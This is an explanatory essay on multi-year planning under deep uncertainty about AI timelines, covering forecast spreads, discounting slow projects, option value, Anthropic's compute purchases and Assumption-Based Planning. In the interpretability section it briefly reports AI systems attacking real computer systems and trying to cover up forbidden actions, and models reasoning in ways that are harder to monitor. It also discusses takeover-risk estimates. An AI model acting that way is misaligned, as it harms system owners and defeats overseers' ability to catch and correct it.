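# Planning for several years ahead under deep uncertainty about AI, and revising the plan on a schedule

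## What deep uncertainty about AI means for a multi-year plan

Planning under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for people who must commit money or staff, or write laws, for years ahead while they disagree about what those years will bring. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed many of these methods between the 1980s and the early 2000s, and planners have since used them for defence, water supply and climate policy. People whose plans depend on AI face the same problem. A ministry may draft a statute meant to last a decade, an AI company may order power and chips for delivery in three years, and a foundation may fund doctoral students who will graduate in five. Well-informed people disagree about whether AI will have transformed the economy by then or will take another twenty years to do so.

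Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Ordinary risk is milder. A life insurer, for example, cannot tell who will die next year, but mortality tables give the rate, more data make it more precise, and everyone in the firm uses the same table. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures written for policymakers by the British Government Office for Science, overstates the contrast in the case of AI when it says that more data and calculation can settle a question of risk but never one of uncertainty. New data about AI do change people's minds, although they have not yet led informed people to agree.

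AI meets every part of the definition. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but the specific abilities that result are hard to foresee. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and then OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25%. People also disagree about what is at stake, since some regard AI as an important software product and others as a transformation of society with unprecedented risks. They also disagree about how likely different outcomes are, which is the disagreement that matters most for a plan with dates.

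### Three ways to plan

The traditional approach is to forecast and then optimise. The planner gives each future a probability, scores every plan in every future, multiplies, adds, and takes the plan with the highest total:

expected value of a plan = sum over futures of (probability of the future × value of the plan in it)

Suppose a funder is choosing between a five-year training programme for AI policy researchers and a series of quick projects. (All figures here are illustrative.) The programme is worth 100 if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. It is worth only 10 if the AI arrives first. The quick projects are worth 60 either way. If p is the probability that the AI arrives first, the programme's expected value is 100(1 − p) + 10p, or 100 − 90p. At p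 = 0.2 the expected value is 82, so the funder should start the programme. At p = 0.5 it is 55, so the funder should choose the quick projects. If two board members hold these two probabilities, the calculation is correct for each of them but can't resolve their disagreement.

Another approach is to look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is best in none. The funder might find a shorter fellowship worth 75 if the AI comes late and 50 if it comes early. That is 25 short of the best choice in the late future and 10 short in the early one, and both board members can accept it without agreeing on p. But if the AI does come late, the funder will have given up a quarter of what the full programme would have achieved.

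A plan can also be built to change. The funder admits one cohort, holds back the rest of the money, and writes down in advance which developments would move that money to quick projects. This keeps the large payoff possible, but good students may avoid a programme that could end before they finish, and the switch is useful only if the warning comes early enough to act on. Planners often combine robustness with planned change by choosing a first step that is safe in most futures and attaching conditions to later steps.

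These methods grew out of a dispute at RAND over computer simulations of combat. In the early 1980s RAND was putting great effort into these simulations, which were meant to inform decisions on weapons and strategy, but some of its own staff distrusted them. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set sail a few days later. The doubters challenged the modellers to predict the war, since everyone knew which forces each side would bring and the long voyage left time for the analysis. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight, not predictions. The doubters questioned how much that insight was worth if nobody could trust the model's predictions.

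Britain won, but lost a ship to an unexpectedly effective missile attack. Analysts in the RAND tradition now think the doubters should have asked whether the simulations, run many times on different assumptions, could have helped the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them. After the Cold War, RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning to help the US Army adjust its plans. Planners using it search a written plan for the assumptions that would make it fail if they proved wrong. Robust Decision Making, which RAND researchers set out in 2003, combined this search with repeated simulation. A computer runs a proposed plan through a very large number of futures, analysts look for what the failures have in common, and the planners repair the plan and run it again. Forecasting requires people to agree on the odds before they can rank plans, but Robust Decision Making starts from the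 plans, so people who will never agree on the odds may still agree on what to do.

### How far apart the forecasts lie

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares a number of these timelines, and its main observation is that the individual distributions are very wide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is known for expecting advanced AI soon. His likeliest single year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away.

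The funder's two board members are therefore realistic. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, while Kokotajlo gave even odds that his own milestone would arrive within about four years. Other forecasts are further apart. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equal to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The milestones differ, which explains some of the gap but hardly all of it.

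A single number leaves out most of this uncertainty. Kokotajlo's distribution put a 28% chance on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. By that distribution, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term had about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Those figures come from earlier in 2026, and some have since changed a lot. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, publishes its revisions. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).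 In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

As of November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, for a closely similar milestone, implied a chance between 10% and 27%.

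The largest single cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic gave it unusual access. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and automation by AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace is continuing. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

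Outsiders cannot check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several readings even for those who saw it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents contrary evidence from other companies, comparing extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own research work. One extrapolation for 1 September has AI completing tasks that take humans 26.7 hours with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has published little, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they examined. A government planning for the whole industry has to allow for both possibilities.

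Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than blend the distributions of three leading forecasters, and a blended distribution can be used directly to calculate expected value. That may be good enough for a single decision next week. For a plan lasting years, the uncertainty seems deep as well as broad, because the plan needs odds that hold at least until its next revision, and the odds from one of the most careful forecasting groups held for less than three months. One surprise does not prove that the group's method is bad, since events given a 4% chance do sometimes happen to well-calibrated forecasters, and METR's estimate could be wrong. But it would be unwise to build a five-year budget on the assumption that this autumn's distribution will hold up better than the summer's did.

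### How fast the facts move

Present-day measurements also go out of date quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider METR's measure of task length the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. METR times human experts on a collection of software tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time the humans took. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve puts its success rate at 50%. The Government Office for Science reports a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months.

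According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the hours in this figure measure how long a human would need, not how long the AI works, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the scale from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings since March 2024 fall within that 2-to-30-minute range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

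The measure is also nearing the upper limit of what it can reliably measure. Since May 2026, METR has marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo was using in April, a 12-hour horizon would pass 16 hours in less than two months. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A five-year plan that relied on this measure at the start of 2026 needed a different one by the summer.

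In November, headlines shifted to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to be useful. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of this loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

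The break could be a one-off catch-up or a lasting acceleration. The data so far fit both, and the two possibilities call for different plans. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was now getting the accumulated gains all at once. If so, the steep line should flatten once those gains are used up. Two broader indexes of capability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use long outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss does not capture the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems.

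### Acting before the answer is in

Ord says people in policy tend to respond to this uncertainty with one of two mistakes. One is to pick whichever date suits them, so long as some expert finds it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt.

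The other mistake is to wait for certainty. Waiting is sensible when the answer will arrive before the decision has to be made. But Ord expects the question of timing to stay open until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. Kolt and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the study of complex systems. They give the example of an epidemic, in which closing a border can work if done early on thin evidence but may achieve nothing if delayed until the evidence is complete.

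The obvious remedy for both mistakes is to act now on the full range of credible dates, but that range can change within months. A plan made on this basis in August 2026 would already have needed another look in November. Scheduled replanning means revising a plan on dates fixed when it is adopted, whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong. Fixed dates help because people don't always notice when an assumption is failing, and busy people put reviews off. Even the AI Futures Project, which intends to revise its forecasts every quarter, published its second-quarter update in mid-August, partly because it had been busy with another publication.

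Planners work in a fixed order. They first decide which long commitments they must make now and which can wait. They list the plan's assumptions, identify the ones it depends on, and test the plan against several different futures. Then they choose a course of action and work out which assumptions it depends on most. Before starting, they write down what evidence would change the plan and how they would respond, and they schedule the first review.

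## Deciding which long commitments to make now

Most decisions in a multi-year plan can wait. The exceptions are usually those with a long lead time, the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect. The last safe date for a decision is the date the result is needed minus the lead time. Suppose a ministry wants a working AI inspectorate by January 2030, and needs one year to pass the law and two more to recruit and train inspectors. It has to decide by January 2027, even if forecasts are still unsettled then.

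The cost of reversal matters as much as the lead time. It includes money the planner cannot get back, penalties in contracts, and the goodwill of people who had relied on the plan. Lead time and cost of reversal together give a rough way to sort a list of decisions:

| | Cheap to reverse | Costly to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Short lead time** | Decide when the need arises (a monthly software subscription) | Wait for better evidence (releasing a model's weights, which nobody can recall) |
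| **Long lead time** | Start now and review later (joining the queue for a grid connection) | Analyse before committing (a data centre, a statute, a new research field) |

Slow commitments that are hard to undo are the difficult ones to decide on, because the planner has little evidence and a mistake can do serious damage. Sometimes the planner can redesign them. A foundation that wants a ten-year research centre can promise three years of funding and a decision on renewal in the second year. The centre will find it harder to recruit, but the foundation will lose less money if it withdraws. If a commitment can't be redesigned, the planner has to estimate what it is worth, given that AI may make it obsolete.

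### Discounting a slow project

The simplest correction is to multiply a project's value by the chance that it produces results before transformative AI arrives. In his essay for Forethought, Ord does this for a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, and wait for publication and then a year or more for it to influence anyone. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it. Ord used to think there was no time left to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

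Ord's sum treats an overtaken book as worthless. Many projects would keep some value, so a fuller version is:

discounted value = (1 − p) × value if finished in time + p × value if overtaken

Here p is the chance that transformative AI arrives first. The funder's training programme, which keeps a tenth of its value if that happens, is one such case.

Whether a long commitment is worth making now depends heavily on whose timeline the planner uses. Ord's median is about twelve years away, so even a ten-year project would keep somewhat more than half its value. Under the distribution Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026, which had a median of 2030, a five-year book begun that year would lose more than half its value. The AI Futures Project's November figures imply a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before a project due to finish at the end of 2027 is complete.

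Two further multipliers favour opposite choices. Growth favours some slow projects, because their effects compound. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to the world's poorest. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord reckons that the organisation has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also cites AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners. The other multiplier, neglect, favours direct work now. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance today than probably will later, so an extra person adds more now. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

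Suppose, for illustration, that a quick project has a baseline value of 1, that growth would raise the value of a five-year project to 3, and that neglect raises the value of quick work done now to 2. If p is the chance that the five-year project ends up worth nothing, then at p = 0.2 its expected value is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is better than the quick project's 2. At p = 0.5 its expected value falls to 1.5, and the quick project is the better choice.

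Past growth gives a very rough idea of how large the neglect multiplier might be. Two researchers at Forethought estimate that the effective altruism movement, a source of money and staff for AI safety, grows by 10–25% a year. At that rate, a field would be 1.6 to 3.1 times as large after five years. If every doubling of a field's effort adds about the same amount of value, one more person is worth 1.6 to 3.1 times as much at the start of that period as at the end. That assumption is very uncertain, and AI safety may grow faster than the movement has.

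Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He reasons that the best option is often several times better than the second best, so it can lose much of its value and stay ahead. His guess seems reasonable on his own timeline but too generous on the AI Futures Project's. His examples are all projects that finished in time, so they show how much a slow project can achieve but not how often slow projects succeed.

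Late arrival also reduces the value of some slow projects. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may lead the industry, China may have built its own advanced chip industry in response to export controls, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI regulation. A ten-year programme designed around today's companies and politicians could then fail even if it had time to finish before the AI arrived. Ord therefore advises people planning for late arrival to rely less on present conditions and to consider approaches that would not work yet.

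### Where an effort counts most

The discount takes account of how likely each arrival date is. A planner also needs to know how much difference the work would make if AI arrived on that date. The same two Forethought researchers tried to estimate this for work that reduces the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The value of such work is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that humanity gets to keep:

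value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

The researchers measured the value of the future on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Each researcher multiplied four probabilities: that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values end up in charge, and that society does not go wrong in reflecting on those values or combining them. They did this for three possible dates for AI becoming able to do AI research without human help.

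| Date of fully automated AI research | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More optimistic researcher | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| More pessimistic researcher | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of three to five on how good the future will be, but both give 2035 the highest value. The 2035 value is 1.29 times the 2027 value for the optimist (0.27/0.21) and 1.54 times for the pessimist (0.068/0.044). Suppose a research group could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI arrived in 2035. On the optimist's figures, it should concentrate on 2027 only if it could cut the risk by more than 1.29 points if AI arrived then. On the pessimist's figures, the cut would have to be more than 1.54 points.

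The thresholds assume that both dates are equally likely. If the group thought 2035 was twice as likely as 2027, the thresholds would double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points. If it thought 2027 was twice as likely as 2035, they would halve, and 2027 would be the better date to plan for even if the group could achieve somewhat less in that case.

The paper presents these numbers as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and describes several of the inputs as guesses. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the probabilities about values and reflection, which are the hardest to check. The paper says that early arrival lowers the value of the future mainly by making extreme concentration of power more likely, but that probability alone accounts for a difference of only 5–8%. The optimist's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to nearly 0.16, not 0.14 as the paper reports, although 2035 stays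 ahead either way. A planner can use the same method with different numbers.

The two researchers give different advice to different people because some can do much more at short notice than others. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start today may well achieve 30–50% more if AI comes early, since skilled people would then be the scarcest resource, so the two think these people should focus on early arrival. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, when new staff still need training and new organisations hardly exist. With more time, they can increase spending gradually. Later arrival also makes it more likely that AI will improve slowly enough to leave a period in which funders can pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control. The two therefore advise funders to plan for something closer to 2035. They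 tentatively suggest 2045 for people trying to improve the future on the assumption that no takeover happens.

Planners have good reason to lean further towards early arrival than this. Work aimed at an early date tends to remain useful if AI comes late, because the people it trained and the methods it produced are still there, whereas work aimed at a late date may have produced almost nothing if AI comes early. To use illustrative figures again, say a project aimed at early arrival is worth 10 if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late, while a project aimed at late arrival is worth 1 if AI comes early and 10 if it comes late. If the chance of early arrival is p, the early project has an expected value of 6 + 4p and the late one 10 − 9p, so the early project is better when p is above about 31%. That threshold would be 50% if each project were worth 10 in the case it was aimed at and nothing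 in the other.

The two researchers partly agree, because they expect work on early arrival to build a research community that could later turn to other problems. But they say some work for late arrival also has to begin now. Work that depends on ten years of doctoral training can't wait until the ninth year. How much the work on early arrival would help with late arrival is a matter of judgement, and it surely varies between projects. For example, a technique for monitoring today's models may work badly on models built differently.

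Another objection is that a single organisation cannot plan for a probability distribution. A group of eight people that tries to prepare for 2027, 2035 and 2045 may do all three badly, and could achieve more by resolving to solve its part of the problem by a particular year. This argument is persuasive for a small group, provided that its work would do little harm if the date proved wrong. Planning around one date is more dangerous when the plan uses up money or credibility in a gamble on early arrival, since such a plan can look good only to someone overconfident about the date.

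Ord's recommendation applies to the whole portfolio, in which different groups can prepare for different dates. He wants governments, academics and civil society to give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He suspects that the professionals already working on AI risk may have gone beyond that and be betting on an early date. Large funders are in the best position to correct this, since they can see more of the portfolio than any one group and can pay for the missing parts.

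### What waiting is worth

Discounting shows what a commitment is worth today. The planner must also compare that with the value of waiting and choosing later, knowing more. The extra value of keeping a choice open is called option value.

Suppose a commitment costs 10 and returns either 24 or nothing, with equal odds. (These figures are illustrative.) Acting now is worth

0.5 × 24 − 10 = 2

Now suppose the planner can wait a year, and the delay costs 10% of the return, so that success brings 21.6. If the year settles the question, the planner pays the 10 only when the answer is good:

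0.5 × (21.6 − 10) = 5.8

If the year settles nothing and the planner commits anyway, the result is

0.5 × 21.6 − 10 = 0.8

So waiting gains 3.8 if the planner learns the answer and loses 1.2 if not. If q is the chance that the year settles the question, waiting is worth 0.8 + 5q, which is more than the 2 from acting now when q is above 24%. Even when the year is certain to settle the question, acting now is better if the delay would reduce the return by more than about 42%. Part of that loss comes from the chance that AI arrives during the year. Ord's one-in-five chance over five years comes to a little over 4% a year if the risk is spread evenly, and a planner with a shorter timeline would need a much larger figure.

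The decision also depends on how much the planner can recover by cancelling. Suppose the planner commits now, learns the answer after a year, and can then cancel a bad commitment and recover an amount r of the outlay. Committing now is then worth 2 + 0.5r, which exceeds 5.8 when r is above 7.6. In this example, a planner who would lose less than 2.4 of the 10 by cancelling should commit now, even though waiting would resolve the uncertainty. A planner who will know the answer in a year could also pay a deposit to secure the full return of 24. The deposit is worth up to 1.2, the amount by which the delay would otherwise reduce the expected value.

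Whether to commit now or wait depends largely on what the planner hopes to learn. If Ord is right, a planner who is waiting to learn the date of transformative AI has a low q and should usually act. Narrower questions may be settled sooner. For example, another year of data should show a good deal about whether the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 was a one-off catch-up, so someone whose commitment depends mainly on that has a reason to wait. Someone who wants to wait "until things are clearer" should be able to say which question will be clearer and how likely it is to be settled before the last safe date.

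### Buying computing power before the customers arrive

AI companies make these choices with very large sums at stake. They need computing power to serve customers and train new models, and a data centre takes a year or two to build, so they have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be.

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to between $8 billion and $10 billion, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He said he did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. A company loses customers to competitors if it buys too little computing power and risks bankruptcy if it buys too much. Amodei wanted to buy an amount Anthropic could be confident about "even in the 10th percentile scenario".

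On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei gave figures to illustrate the danger of buying too much computing power. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and the company could order computing power to match. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company. Fivefold growth instead of tenfold, or a breakthrough that came a year late, would have the same result. Amodei said that Anthropic had therefore bought enough computing power for fairly strong growth, but not for tenfold growth.

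Operations researchers have a standard solution to a simpler form of this problem, called the newsvendor rule. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. Each copy too few loses a profit, which is the cost of underbuying. Each copy too many loses what the seller paid for it, which is the cost of overbuying. An extra copy is worth buying as long as the chance of selling it, multiplied by the cost of underbuying, is greater than the chance of not selling it, multiplied by the cost of overbuying. The seller should therefore stop at this percentile of demand:

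best percentile = cost of underbuying ÷ (cost of underbuying + cost of overbuying)

If overbuying costs three times as much per unit as underbuying, the amount that minimizes the average loss is the 25th percentile of demand, since 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. Suppose, for illustration, that demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 60 units, and that each unit short costs 1 and each unit left over costs 3. The 25th percentile is 30 units, and buying that many leads to an average loss of 15. Buying either 20 units or the median of 40 leads to an average loss of 20.

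A company that follows the rule with these costs will run short three times out of four, so a shortage is weak evidence that it bought the wrong amount.

For computing power, the best percentile depends on the profit margin. If each dollar spent on computing brings in r dollars of revenue when there is a customer for it, spending a dollar too little loses r − 1 dollars of profit and spending a dollar too much loses 1 dollar. The best percentile is then (r − 1) ÷ r. Revenue of $1.33 per dollar gives the 25th percentile, $2 gives the 50th and $3 gives the 67th. In a simplified model that Amodei sketched on the podcast, $50 billion of computing supports $150 billion of revenue, so r is 3. He also noted that a company with too few customers can use the spare capacity for research, which reduces the loss from overbuying and raises the best percentile further.

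By this calculation, an AI company should buy enough to meet more than the median demand. Amodei is cautious because a large enough surplus would bankrupt the company, whereas under the newsvendor rule each extra surplus unit adds the same loss. His 10th percentile seems to be a test of survival, meaning that the company must still be able to pay for whatever it buys if demand turns out that low.

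To illustrate the test, suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 100 units, each unit of computing costs 1, and each unit that serves a customer brings in 2. Under the newsvendor rule, the company should buy the median, 55 units. But at the 10th percentile, demand is 19 and revenue is 38, which is 17 less than the bill. Unless the company has 17 in reserve or can borrow it, it should buy no more than 38 units. If each unit brought in 3, revenue at the 10th percentile would be 57 and the limit would rise to 57 units. Amodei made the same point when he said that Anthropic's margins determine how much of a buffer it has.

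Demand turned out to be far above the plan. Amodei told a developer conference in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to VentureBeat. The company ran short of computing power and imposed usage limits that frustrated its customers, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It responded in part by renting capacity that Elon Musk's companies were not using.

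Anthropic has since bought on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before it offered shares to the public, sets out its obligations. The total depends on what is counted. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives between $542 billion and $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives roughly $800 billion.

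Forlini also reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, even $542 billion would last about 24 years, so Anthropic has committed itself to growing a great deal.

Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of the money it has committed however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It is also protected by its cash, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion, and by its revenue, which was a little over $2 for each dollar of computing in the second quarter. But revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, but Amodei said in February that even fivefold growth would ruin a company that had bought enough computing for tenfold growth.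 Outsiders don't know what growth Anthropic bought for, so they cannot tell whether it has bought too much.

The contracts preserve some option value. Forlini reports that they run for one to 20 years, and that $125 billion to $150 billion of the capacity starts only between 2028 and 2031. If demand disappoints, a company can let its short contracts expire, though the long ones continue. Anthropic's May agreement with SpaceX is much easier to leave. According to InterCapital, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can withdraw on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion, out of a total of up to $45 billion. SpaceX can also take the capacity back on the same notice, possibly when Anthropic needs it most.

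Anthropic is also trying to make demand more predictable. As Kahn describes, it offers business customers lower prices for signing non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. The discounts give up some margin to narrow the range of demand, which is a sensible trade for a company whose main danger is a bad year it cannot pay for.

A company with too much computing power may be able to resell it, as Musk's companies did. Resale would lower the cost of overbuying and justify a larger purchase. But Musk's companies found a buyer because another AI company was desperately short of computing power. If demand for AI slowed across the industry, many companies would try to sell at once and the price would fall. Resale value is therefore least dependable when a company would need it, so a cautious planner should leave most of it out of the 10th-percentile test.

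### A research team shortens its horizon

Research teams mostly commit people's time, and they also have to choose how far ahead to work. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what goes on inside an AI model as it produces its answers. For years the team aimed to understand these mechanisms completely by breaking models down into components that people can interpret and describing how the components work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had moved most of its attention to work likely to help with AI safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

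Lindsey argues mainly from present needs. Developers currently catch much bad behaviour by reading a model's outputs and the reasoning it writes down. That may become less reliable, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to produce.

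Quick work is worth much more because it is neglected, and slow work has a lower expected return, so the change would make sense even on Ord's timeline. On the AI Futures Project's timeline, any other choice would be hard to justify. The team has kept some basic research on how models think and generalise, which preserves part of its ability to return to longer projects.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made much the same move a year earlier. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported in December 2025 that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly and measure progress on. Each decision looks reasonable for the team that made it, but together they leave fewer people working on the complete understanding both teams once wanted. That understanding might matter a great deal if transformative AI is fifteen years away.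 A funder who takes that possibility seriously now has a stronger reason to pay for the work elsewhere, because it is more neglected.

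## Listing a plan's assumptions and finding those it rests on

Every long commitment depends on beliefs about the future, and planners seldom write all of them down. Anthropic's computing contracts will pay off only if its revenue keeps growing for years. An AI inspectorate that opens in 2030 will be useful only if inspectors can still check how companies build their models. Planners who list such beliefs can test them, rather than risk discovering one only when it proves false.

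Assumption-Based Planning is a procedure for writing down a plan's assumptions. Dewar, Builder and colleagues set it out in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) after four years of work on the US Army's long-range plans, and Dewar's later book of the same name (2002) extended it to businesses and public bodies. The method improves existing plans but is of little help in writing new ones.

### From a written plan to a short list

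The planner starts with a written plan, preferably one that the organisation is about to carry out. A plan shows its assumptions only after its writers have made hard choices. Dewar and colleagues learned this when they tried the method on an Army list of every modernisation project worth having with unlimited money. The list covered almost anything that could happen, so it showed very little about what the Army expected. They could apply the method once the Army had cut the list to fit a budget.

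The planner next lists the plan's assumptions. Some are stated. To find the others, the planner looks for choices in the text and asks what would have to be true of the world for each to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" is a useful choice to examine because a sensible army might stress defence instead, while "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is less useful because no army would choose the opposite. In an AI statute, a duty that applies only above a certain amount of training computation is worth examining because it rests on the assumption that dangerous models will need that much. There may also be an unstated assumption wherever a plan relies heavily on something but includes no discussion of what to do without it. Planners can also interview the people who wrote the plan, and read their speeches and the studies that preceded it.

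Dewar suggests showing the list to outsiders and telling them it contains every assumption the planners could think of. They often add one that seems obvious to them. He also warns that a plan can introduce new assumptions. Suppose a company responds to a rival's cheaper factory by building its own novel factory. It may be assuming that the equipment will arrive on time and that interest rates will stay stable for three years, neither of which was part of its original analysis of the threat.

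The planner then keeps only the load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. An assumption can concern something important and still not be load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and had spent a lot of money and effort preparing to. But it would operate the same way if it sometimes had to fight alone, so this assumption was not load-bearing. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the Army's whole concept of operations depended on them.

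The planner then keeps only the vulnerable assumptions, meaning those that could plausibly fail within the life of the plan. The plan needs an end date because almost any assumption will fail eventually. To find these vulnerable assumptions, planners list changes that could happen, without trying to predict which will, and match each change to the assumptions it would break. One assumption can fail in several ways. The U.S. Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because European governments asked the Army to leave or because American voters demanded withdrawal. It actually failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which planners would not have picked as the most plausible cause.

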